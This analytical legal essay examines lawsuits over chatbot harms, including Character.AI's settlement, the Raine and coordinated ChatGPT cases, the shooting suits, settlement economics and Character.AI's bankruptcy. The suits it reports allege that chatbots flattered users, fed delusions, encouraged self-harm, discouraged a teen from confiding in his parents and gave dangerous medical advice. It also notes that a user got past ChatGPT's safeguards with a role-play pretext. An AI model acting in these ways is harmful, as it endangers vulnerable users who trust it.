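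Defamation cases also bear on whether chatbot output is speech. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on 24 July Google lost its attempt to escape a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. The ruling only requires Google to defend the case, but a defamation suit makes sense only if the output can convey a false statement about someone. Dobson Santiago makes this point about *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia judge applied the usual First Amendment rules on fault in May 2025 and found for OpenAI. If more courts treat AI output this way, it will be harder to argue that "words strung together" by a model are not speech. Companies might then have a better defence against suits by families, though they might also lose some libel cases.

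Hilbert overstates the law when he reads the decisions as converging on the principle that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do. Of the four cases he treats as landmarks, only *Garcia* concerned a chatbot, and it ended without a finding of liability. He describes another, about Workday's hiring tool, as holding the company liable, but the 2024 ruling only allowed the claim to proceed.

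### The Florida State University suits

The closest test of Judge Conway's reasoning may come from another federal court in Florida. Tiru Chabba was among those killed when a gunman attacked Florida State University in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025. On 10 May 2026, Vandana Joshi, who represents Chabba's estate, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in the Northern District of Florida. Judges there must apply the same state law that Judge Conway applied, and they can follow her order but are not bound by it.

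Joshi's 76-page complaint, as Rinkerman summarises it, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions and gave him information that he used to plan the attack. The claims against OpenAI include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which makes a person liable for handing a dangerous object to someone unfit to have it. Joshi argues that OpenAI could have suspended or restricted Ikner's account. She also anticipates a Section 230 defence, arguing that OpenAI creates its chatbot's replies rather than passively storing other people's information.

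In one motion over the FSU shooting, OpenAI denied that it could have foreseen the attack or that it owed anyone a warning that might have stopped it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026, it asked the court to dismiss three suits over the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its position that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one". The widow of a man killed in the attack has told the court that OpenAI cannot hide behind the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

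The plaintiffs have a harder causation problem than Garcia did, because a third person's crime came between the chatbot and the deaths. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* examines when a duty to design a product safely becomes liability for what other people do with it. Joshi's best answer is her allegation that ChatGPT lacked a proper way to refer dangerous conversations to a human. On that account, OpenAI's ignorance of the plan is part of the defect, so it can't excuse the company. OpenAI could add a referral system without changing any of ChatGPT's replies, which makes its absence similar to the missing age checks in *Garcia*. But jurors would have to read the conversations to decide whether the system should have been triggered.

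The claim that ChatGPT supplied useful facts is weaker. The publisher of a murder manual lost First Amendment protection in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), but it had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession. A judge who followed *Garcia* could therefore let the design claims continue and dismiss any claims that depend on the information itself.

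## Whether the settlement moved the suits against OpenAI and others

By December 2026, OpenAI faced more than seventy private suits over ChatGPT. At least ten were filed before the Character.AI parties announced their settlement in early January, so the settlement cannot have prompted those. It may have encouraged some of the later suits, but their dates and subjects suggest that other causes mattered more.

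### How one settlement could affect other companies

The most direct link between the Character.AI and OpenAI suits is the plaintiffs' lawyers. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) jointly brought Garcia's case and later sued OpenAI together. In November 2025 they asked the California courts to put their ChatGPT cases before one judge. In that petition, published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they wrote that the first suit against OpenAI "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings and claims". They had also hired AI experts whose evidence they expected to use again.

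All of that carried over before anyone settled. These lawyers learned from the settlement what Character.AI and Google had paid, which OpenAI presumably does not know. They cannot disclose a confidential figure, but it will probably influence what they think a similar claim is worth. That could raise the price of settling with OpenAI without outsiders noticing.

News that families had received money could also bring in new plaintiffs, by prompting other parents to call a lawyer and law firms to take cases they once would have thought too risky. Secrecy weakens this effect, because neither the parents nor the firms know whether the payment was large. The settlement also could not easily have financed other suits in the first nine months of 2026, because the individual approvals came only in October.

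Insurers and company boards could react to the settlement too. An insurer has few past claims for judging the risk of covering a chatbot maker, so a single large payment might lead it to raise its price or exclude such claims. A board might set aside more money for lawsuits or approve a safety feature it had thought too expensive. Both would also need some idea of the settlement amount, though an insurer that helped pay it would already know.

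### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists their claims as strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Garcia had made the same four product claims, and Judge Conway had let them proceed three months before the Raines sued.

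Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by November was telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages for signs of self-harm and that the company did nothing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their argument that OpenAI "had the ability to identify and stop dangerous conversations", because it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

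If the Raines can prove that OpenAI was already running a detector, they'll have an easier time than Garcia would have had in showing that a safer design was feasible. They can argue that OpenAI should have used the detector to trigger a safeguard, whereas Garcia's lawyers had to propose safeguards that Character.AI lacked.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. Besides the crisis resources that ChatGPT had offered Adam, it made several arguments:

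- He had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.
- He had obtained information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service.
- He had got around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying that he was "building a character".
- He had broken the terms of use, which forbid using the service for self-harm.

The first two points concern causation and could be strong if the medical evidence and his messages support them. His pretext about a character could help either side. It shows that ChatGPT had safeguards, but if a 16-year-old could get past them with a familiar excuse, a jury might decide they were badly designed. The argument about the terms of use is the weakest, because makers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse under product liability law.

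On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post on helping users in distress. It said it would make its newer model quicker to offer crisis resources, and announced plans for parental controls. If a lawsuit prompted those changes, it was the Raines' suit, which came more than four months before the Character.AI settlement.

### The coordinated California cases

On 6 November 2025, Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits, for six adults and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey (Fortune, 2025). Four of the seven had died by suicide. The other three said that ChatGPT had caused or worsened delusions. All seven suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, too early and despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree with its users).

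Eight days later the lawyers filed their petition to coordinate these seven cases with *Raine*. They listed features common to all eight complaints, including a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner and a tendency to prolong conversations. Most of these resemble the design choices Garcia had criticised. Four complaints also based a claim of negligence per se on a California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

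Eugene Volokh posted the petition and the resulting order in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), and warned that such a motion is naturally "a partisan presentation". The lawyers had good reason to make the cases sound alike, because a judge coordinates suits only if they share important questions. But the plaintiffs ranged from parents of dead teenagers to a 48-year-old man who said he had become delusional, and causation will differ greatly from case to case.

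Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition on 30 January 2026 and granted it in an order dated 3 February. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, which had sued over a killing in Connecticut, opposed it. The law firm Edelson represents both. Its objection may have been about delay, because Murphy also paused every included case until a trial judge took over.

His order names twelve cases, the eight in the petition and four that later plaintiffs asked to add. Nine have 2025 case numbers and three have 2026 numbers. Other counts are in circulation:

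- Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives 13. It appeared the day before the written order and may have included a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which Judge Murphy left out because he had no evidence of proper notice.
- Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) gives 10. It describes an "initial batch" that the Judicial Council, which administers California's courts, had agreed to coordinate by 12 March.

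The proceeding, officially *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431, is now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. It had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and the Focal describes that question as still central to the litigation.

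As of early December, there was no reported trial date or ruling on a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. The pause explains part of the delay, because Judge Murphy barred further proceedings on demurrers while it lasted. The Raines had apparently gone fifteen months without a ruling on their main claims, whereas Garcia had one within seven months of suing.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has settled any of these cases. The Focal's article describes the 33 suits as a continuing dispute, but a confidential settlement with one family could easily go unreported.

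OpenAI's support for coordination looks like preparation for a long court fight. Coordination lets a defendant facing dozens of suits argue each legal point once, before one judge, and lets its executives testify only once. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases alone would require questioning at least 20 OpenAI staff and 15 experts. But coordination also makes it easier to settle many cases together, and the lawyers listed settlement talks among the work a single judge could oversee more efficiently.

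Any review of Judge Schulman's decision would go to California's First District Court of Appeal, which Judge Murphy designated to hear it. A published decision from that court on whether ChatGPT is a product would set binding precedent, which neither Judge Conway's order nor the Character.AI settlement could do.

### The Soelberg suits

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025. That case is among the twelve in Judge Murphy's order. Later in December, Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco.

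According to Lyons, ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that enemies had put computer chips in his brain and that his mother was trying to kill him. The two suits against OpenAI rely on many of the same conversations. Adams's estate is suing over her killing by Soelberg, the ChatGPT user, and Soelberg's estate is suing over his own death.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case while the state case went ahead. It relied on the Supreme Court's 1976 Colorado River doctrine, which sometimes lets a federal court give way to a parallel state suit. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, because a chatbot that encourages violence towards others does not necessarily encourage self-harm.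 Daily Journal reports that he also thought the failure-to-warn claims might differ, since OpenAI could have known about one risk and not the other.

Judge Seeborg did not decide whether Lyons's claims were legally sound. But OpenAI now has to defend itself over the same deaths before two judges, either of whom could be first to rule on whether ChatGPT is a product. That puts more definite pressure on OpenAI than another company's confidential payment does, and both suits predate the settlement.

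### The suits filed in 2026

The table lists the private suits against OpenAI whose approximate filing dates are known. It leaves out at least a dozen of the 33 coordinated cases. State attorneys general have also sued, eight of them on a single day in October.

| Filed | Plaintiffs | Court | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines | San Francisco Superior Court | 1 |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven ChatGPT users or their families | Los Angeles and San Francisco Superior Courts | 7 |
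| December 2025 | The estates of Adams and Soelberg | San Francisco Superior Court; federal court, San Francisco | 2 |
| By 29 January 2026 | DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray | San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles Superior Courts | 3 |
| 9 April 2026 | A woman who says a ChatGPT user stalked her | San Francisco Superior Court | 1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Families of people shot at Tumbler Ridge | Federal court, San Francisco | 7 |
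| By October 2026 | Joshi and others, over the Florida State University shooting | Federal court, Florida | 3 |
| June and July 2026 | A bereaved mother, a man with bipolar disorder and a pastor | California courts | 3 |
| 2 September 2026 | People present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Federal court, San Francisco | 30 |
| 13 and 14 October 2026 | Habib, Hill, Works, Gates and a proposed class of children | San Francisco Superior Court; federal court, northern California | 5 |
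| Late October 2026 | Parents of a woman with epilepsy | California state court | 1 |

The largest group of suits concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Seven families sued in April, alleging that OpenAI had supplied a dangerously defective chatbot and had failed to tell the authorities about the shooter. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning". In September, 30 people who were present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that they accuse OpenAI's executives of caring more about the company's image than about public safety.

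These suits have little in common with the ones Character.AI settled. The plaintiffs are not users or users' parents, and their main complaint is that OpenAI kept quiet about a danger it had noticed. The Character.AI families alleged that the chatbot itself drew their children in and harmed them.

The plaintiff in the stalking case, who is suing anonymously, says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI suspended his account on 8 April, and she sued the next day. The following week, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Garcia had also asked for a court order controlling a chatbot company's conduct, but never got a ruling on the request.

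Several of the summer and autumn suits allege medical harm. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of the woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A court could treat such advice as a badly performed professional service, which would raise different questions from those raised by a companion chatbot's design.

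The suit closest to Garcia's came from Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026. Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had made Mathias believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought the case with Bergman's firm, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations without being asked. That would make it harder for OpenAI to blame an earlier illness, as it has done in *Raine*. But the complaint is largely about ideas, which Judge Conway excluded from product liability.

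Tech Justice Law filed two other suits that week with McKool Smith, a large trial firm that had no part in the Character.AI cases. The plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, both say that ChatGPT caused psychosis, from which they are recovering. McKool Smith may have joined because lawyers had begun to see chatbot suits as profitable. But it joined seven months after the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube, which could explain its involvement just as well.

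### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google is the most interesting test of whether the settlement changed a defendant's behaviour, because it was a party to the deal. In May 2026, four months after agreeing to settle over Character.AI, it asked the San Jose court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. The earlier settlement evidently did not lead Google to settle this suit at the first opportunity. But Google had also tried to have Garcia's suit dismissed and settled only after that motion failed, so it may be following the same course here.

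Microsoft's position in the Adams case resembles Google's in *Garcia*, since the plaintiffs are suing a rich partner as well as the company that runs the chatbot. First County Bank named Microsoft as a defendant a month before the settlement. The bank's lawyers could have got the idea from Judge Conway's order, which kept Google as a defendant in *Garcia*.

Loizos guessed in January that Meta would be nervous too. Much less is publicly known about private suits over Meta's chatbots. Its large settlements in 2026 concerned social media, and its own trial losses explain them better than Character.AI's actions do.

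### Before and after the settlement

The number of suits rose sharply in 2026, but forty of the new ones arose from two shootings. The Tumbler Ridge attack happened a month after the settlement notices, and Mathias Habib's death also came after them, so nobody could have sued over either one earlier.

The coordinated California cases are a better comparison because most of them make similar claims. Nine were filed in the four months between the Raines' complaint and the end of 2025, or about two a month. If all the others were new in 2026, 24 were filed over the next eleven months, again about two a month. These numbers are small, seven of the first nine cases were filed on a single day, and some cases may have joined the proceeding long after they were filed. Even so, if the settlement had strongly encouraged families to sue, the rate should have risen visibly.

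Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers knew most about the settlement, did not file suits against OpenAI any faster after it either. It had helped to file eight by the end of 2025. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, put Tech Justice Law's total at a dozen before it filed four more on 14 October 2026. So it helped to file about as many suits in the nine months after the settlement as in the four months before.

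The three coordinated suits from January 2026 are unlikely to be a response to the settlement, even if they came after the announcement, because such cases take time to prepare. Garcia's lawyers said they had begun investigating chatbot harms in July 2024, three months before they sued. Suits from April onwards could have started with a parent who read about the settlement, but no plaintiff is known to have said so.

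The subjects of the later suits also suggest that the settlement did not have a large effect. Among the 2026 suits in the table, only Habib's clearly concerns a child harmed by conversations with a chatbot, though the unlisted coordinated cases may include others. The settlement showed that companies would pay over harm to children from companion chatbots, so if it had prompted many of the later suits, more of them would probably make similar claims.

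### Other explanations

Many of the later plaintiffs may have had lawyers before the settlement. In their November 2025 petition, Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project said they were investigating "dozens of other potential claimants" against OpenAI, which would be enough to account for every case that joined the proceeding in 2026. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) already discussed a possible mass action over chatbots. The courts had also started to prepare for one by December, when the Judicial Council assigned a judge to consider coordination, according to a January 2026 Law360 article.

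Judge Conway's May 2025 order more plausibly influenced how the plaintiffs framed their cases than the settlement did, since her ruling on strict liability came before all of them. At the time, the Tech Justice Law Project pointed out that Character.AI's founders remained in the case. Each of the first eight complaints against OpenAI names Altman personally.

OpenAI also had far more users than Character.AI. In August 2025 it claimed more than 700 million a week, about 68 million of them in the United States. A small risk across that many people would produce a steady supply of potential plaintiffs, who could see from the heavy coverage of the Raines' suit that a legal claim was possible. The plaintiffs in all eight cases in the petition blame GPT-4o for harm in or after April 2025. California generally gives families two years to sue for wrongful death, so more suits over the same model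 would probably have followed in 2026 whatever Character.AI did.

The social media litigation supplied the suits against AI companies with lawyers, arguments and, from March 2026, a jury verdict. Bergman founded his firm in 2021 to bring social media cases. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, describes the AI suits as the same strategy applied to a new target and mentions the Character.AI settlement as one event among several. This reasonably explains where the arguments came from, but it doesn't separate the settlement's effect from that of the verdict.

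Juries in general may also have become more generous. In an article on California cases that Crowell & Moring republished, a lawyer named Yaghoubtil described a sharp rise in the state's wrongful death verdicts. He expected it to continue because the public increasingly wants to hold companies accountable. Such a trend would encourage suits against OpenAI and would also have given Character.AI a reason to settle, so the settlement and the suits could both have happened without either causing the other.

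### What would count as evidence of pressure

OpenAI's conduct in court shows no obvious sign that the settlement changed its approach. Since January it has tried to stop Lyons's federal case and asked a Florida court to dismiss the suits over the university shooting. But the Character.AI defendants also fought hard until they had lost their main motions, and OpenAI isn't known to have lost a comparable one. Its willingness to fight now is therefore only weak evidence that the settlement had no effect.

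Law firms' own records would be more revealing. Eleven weeks passed between the Florida settlement notice on 7 January and the Los Angeles verdict on 25 March. If many more families contacted lawyers about chatbots in that period than in the weeks before, the settlement would be a likely cause, although the social media trial was attracting publicity for much of that time. Insurance contracts could also help if insurers began excluding injuries from chatbots early in 2026 and cited the settlement as a reason. OpenAI's board papers might show whether its directors discussed the deal, and the plaintiffs could request them in discovery.

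The clearest public evidence that the settlement influenced OpenAI would be if OpenAI settled *Raine*, *Lacey* and *Habib* before any adverse ruling but kept fighting the suits involving adults. Those three cases all concern teenagers who died by suicide, so they most resemble the claims that Character.AI and Google paid to end. OpenAI would then probably be following Character.AI's example, or at least responding to the same fear of a jury.

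## Whether Character.AI's reasons for settling apply to other companies

Any company facing an expensive trial has a reason to settle, but some of Character.AI's reasons were specific to it. It was losing millions of dollars a month, all five known suits by families concerned children, and the families attacked the chatbots' human manner, which was what the company sold. OpenAI and Google have more money and a wider mix of cases, so they can pay to end some suits and fight others.

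### The arithmetic of settling

Nobody outside the deal knows what the defendants expected to lose at trial, so these figures are invented. A family sues a chatbot company for $20 million, and both sides think the family has a 40 per cent chance of winning. The company's expected loss, its average loss over many such trials, is $8 million. Its lawyers will also charge $5 million for a trial, whether it wins or loses. Going to trial costs the company $13 million on average, so it saves money by settling for anything less.

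The family's expected award is also $8 million, but it would spend $2 million on the trial, so it should accept $6 million or more. Any payment between $6 million and $13 million leaves both sides better off than a trial would. That $7 million range equals their combined legal costs, so when the two sides agree about the odds, they nearly always have room for a deal.

Now suppose the company expects 20 later suits. Each will cost it $1 million more if the first family wins, because other lawyers can use the verdict as a starting figure, and $0.25 million less if the company wins. The saving is smaller because later families can argue that their own evidence is better. A trial then adds 20 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.25) = $5 million to the company's expected costs, and the most it would pay to settle rises to $18 million.

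The family's minimum stays at $6 million, since it gains nothing from other people's suits. But if its lawyers also represent some of the later families, they will know how badly the company wants to avoid a verdict, and they can bargain for part of the extra $5 million. The later suits can also make it possible to settle with an overconfident plaintiff. A family that put its chances of winning at 80 per cent would want at least $14 million, which a company would accept if it expected 20 more suits but not if it faced only one.

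More generally, if the company's chance of losing is *p* and it expects *N* later suits, the most it would pay is 20*p* + 5 + *N*(1.25*p* − 0.25), in millions of dollars. The table applies this formula to a few cases.

| Chance that the company loses | Least the family would accept | Most the company would pay, no later suits | 20 later suits | 70 later suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 7 | 4.5 | Nothing; it prefers a trial |
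| 20% | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 40% | 6 | 13 | 18 | 30.5 |

If the company has a 20 per cent chance of losing, the later suits make no difference, because the possible harm and the possible saving cancel out. A long queue of suits is a reason to settle if the chance is higher, and a reason to go to trial if it is lower. With 70 suits waiting and a 10 per cent chance of losing, the company expects to come out $1.75 million ahead by trying the case.

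These results depend heavily on what a win is worth. An appeals court's decision that a chatbot's messages are protected speech could help a company far more than one jury's verdict. If a win saved $1 million on each of the 20 later suits, the company with a 40 per cent chance of losing would pay at most $9 million, not $18 million. Judge Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in 2025, so Character Technologies would have had to pay for more of the case before it could get such a decision from an appeals court.

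Paying can also invite new suits. If a settlement brought five more families to court than a trial would have, and each cost the company $1 million, its ceiling in the 20-suit example would fall from $18 million back to $13 million. The comparison has to be with a trial because losing in front of a jury attracts plaintiffs too. Character.AI and Google limited this risk by keeping the amount secret and settling with all the known families together.

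There is little sign that the Character.AI settlement led many families to sue OpenAI. But this is weak evidence about whether settling exposes a company to more lawsuits, because OpenAI had not paid anyone in the Character.AI cases. Families with possible claims against Character.AI had much more reason to take notice of the settlement.

### Choosing which cases to fight

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) describes the strategy behind these sums. It distinguishes "repeat players", such as insurers, who deal with the same kind of case again and again, from "one-shotters", such as injured people, who go to court once. A repeat player has specialist lawyers and can survive losing any single case. Unlike most one-shotters, it can therefore consider the legal rule as well as the money, settling where it expects an unfavorable rule and pressing on to judgment where it expects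 a favorable one.

If repeat players choose this way, the published decisions will tend to favour them even when every judge is fair. Galanter also thought that repeat players had to protect their reputation as bargainers. That gives a company a reason to fight some claims that would be cheaper to settle, so that other plaintiffs do not expect to be paid easily.

This account doesn't fit Character Technologies well. The company settled every suit that Matthew Bergman's firm had brought against it for families, rather than settling only the dangerous ones and fighting the rest. A favourable rule is also worth much less to a company that may not survive to use it. Google is a repeat player, but in the Character.AI cases it was defending its connection with someone else's app. It could settle those cases and still argue for the rules it wanted in suits over its own products.

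Bergman's firm is also a repeat player, with many clients and years of litigation against technology companies. Galanter saw that plaintiffs' lawyers could build up expertise this way, but he pointed out that they cannot ethically sacrifice an injured client's case to win a better rule for the next one, as an insurer may do with its own cases. If Character.AI and Google offered Megan Garcia good terms, her lawyers could not properly advise her to refuse for the sake of later families.

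### What set Character.AI apart

None of the children in the five suits was older than 17. A jury would probably have had more sympathy for them than for most adult plaintiffs, and less patience with the argument that users had agreed to the terms of service. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. That is only about one in ten, but the figure dates from a year after the company ended open-ended chat for under-18s, and it may omit children who gave a false age.

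The ban on open-ended chat also made a settlement more useful to Character.AI. Once it had ended the kind of conversations the families complained about, the company could hope that the number of claims over children was limited and that one deal would resolve most of them. OpenAI has less reason to hope for this, because new claims over teenagers can still arise. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son was using ChatGPT in 2026, months after OpenAI announced parental controls.

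Because Character.AI offers companion characters, an unfavourable ruling was more dangerous for it than it would be for OpenAI. If a court had held that a chatbot's affectionate, humanlike manner was a design defect, Character.AI would have had to change the main thing its users came for. OpenAI could make ChatGPT much less warm and still sell it to people who want help with homework or computer code.

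Garcia's decision to sue Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas personally gave two more people a reason to want to settle. A large company can treat a lawsuit as an ordinary business cost, but a founder has to give evidence about his own conduct and may worry about his own money. The settlement did not remove that worry entirely, because both men are also defendants in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*. Families have also sued Sam Altman personally, so this reason for settling isn't unique to Character.AI.

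### Google's $2.7 billion deal

Other companies are less likely to have had a deal like Google's 2024 one with Character Technologies, in which Google hired the founders and obtained a licence but did not buy the company. Contrary Research says that Shazeer went to work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and De Freitas became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Dozens of other employees left, according to Harrison Dupré. Garcia sued weeks later, so the start-up faced the first wrongful death suit of its kind without the people who had designed its product.

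Most of the $2.7 billion cannot have stayed in the business, because the company was bankrupt in just over two years. Computing was its largest expense, and even at the 2024 rate of $13.8 million a month, the money would have covered that expense for more than sixteen years.

The deal gave the families a defendant that could certainly pay. Suppose the chatbot company in the invented example had only $10 million left. The family could then expect to collect 40 per cent of that, or $4 million, and after $2 million in costs it should accept any offer above $2 million. If a rich co-defendant were liable for the whole award, the family's minimum would return to $6 million. The legal theories against Google were still untested, but even a doubtful claim against a company of that size is worth something in a negotiation.

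The deal may also have given Google a particular reason to avoid a trial. Garcia's lawyers would surely have asked a Google executive, in front of a jury, why the company had paid so much to bring back engineers whose chatbot it had once refused to release on safety grounds. Google may have a good answer, since it could want the engineers and the technology without wanting the app, but the questioning would have been uncomfortable.

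Harrison Dupré reports that Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI. As a party to the settlement, he presumably knows at least some of its terms, although a confidentiality clause would normally stop him from sharing them with OpenAI.

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a US company reorganise or sell its assets under court supervision. Character Technologies owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

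The court papers put more weight on ordinary costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes an application in which the company said that AI entertainment had "proven to be costly to develop and grow". It said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its inability to bring in enough cash. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company called its legal costs enormous but admitted that the business was unsustainable even without them.

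Figures from Adams's declaration to the court, which Bot Mutiny takes from Koebler's reporting, support that admission. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month. Its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, so those two expenses alone left it more than $4 million short each month, before legal costs. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after cutting staff, introducing advertising and switching to cheaper models released by other developers.

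Character.AI was already in financial trouble when it agreed to settle in January 2026. In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing, nearly twice its revenue in its best month. It isn't clear whether its directors were considering bankruptcy when it settled.

Being short of money gives a defendant reasons both to settle and to go to trial. A company with $10 million left cannot lose more than that, so a 40 per cent chance of a $20 million verdict costs it $4 million on average, not $8 million, which makes a trial less frightening. But it has to find the $5 million in legal fees while also trying to pay its staff, and a pending suit over a child's death makes it harder to attract an investor or a buyer. On balance, Character Technologies probably had more reason to settle than a richer company facing the same evidence. Google was not short of money, so this can explain at most Character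 Technologies' decision to settle.

### Disney's bid and the sale

When the company entered bankruptcy, it already had a $20 million offer from Disney for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. A year earlier, according to Koebler, Disney had demanded that the company stop using Disney characters without permission. Disney was the "stalking horse", the bidder whose opening offer others have to beat.

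Disney and the company had been working together for some weeks before the filing. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces a notice to bidders and creditors, refers to their 18 September agreement on services during the transition. The families' settlements were still awaiting individual approval then, and received it only the day before the company filed.

A different bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, made the opening offer of $10 million in cash for the app itself. Faisal traces the company to a New York venture fund called Octave Fund I. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale because it included private conversations. Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, a figure also given in *Character.ai sells app and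 ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). Immersive Holdings bid $22.5 million plus other consideration and will become the buyer if Smirks and Pangs drops out.

The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the winning bid at more than $32 million because it counts benefits other than cash. The buyer plans to keep the service running and gets the brand, apps and AI models, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. Disney won its licence, along with some of the company's legal claims, for the original $20 million. The bankruptcy court still had to approve both sales at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of that month.

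Together the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts when it filed. Secured lenders and the professionals running the bankruptcy are normally paid before ordinary creditors. If the company kept losing $8 million a month until the end of December, it would use up more than $20 million. Ordinary creditors therefore have little reason to expect full payment, although the buyer may take over some of the debts as part of its bid.

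### The settlement money and the remaining claimants

The bankruptcy papers that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not show how the court will treat the lawsuits against the company. Nothing made public from the bankruptcy case shows who funded the families' settlement, or in what shares. When it filed, the company had not yet submitted its schedules, the lists of what it owes and to whom. These should show whether the company owes Google money, and how much. Even a large debt to Google would not prove anything about the settlement, because Google had also supplied the company with computing power.

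The source of the money matters to the families. To keep one creditor from doing better than the rest, a bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed. Money from an insurer or another defendant would usually be safe. If the families were still waiting for money from Character Technologies itself on 12 October, they would have had to join the other creditors. Garcia's lawyers gave up her claims for good three days after the bankruptcy filing, which they are unlikely to have done if they thought her payment was at risk.

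The number of remaining claimants is also unclear. The company told the court that its list of people and businesses to notify had more than 200 names, but such a list includes suppliers, landlords and employees as well as anyone threatening to sue. Its phrase "potential litigation related liabilities" could refer to injured users, state governments or copyright owners. The News International wrote on 3 December that the company still faced private suits over suicide and self-harm by children, which may refer to new cases or only to the old ones.

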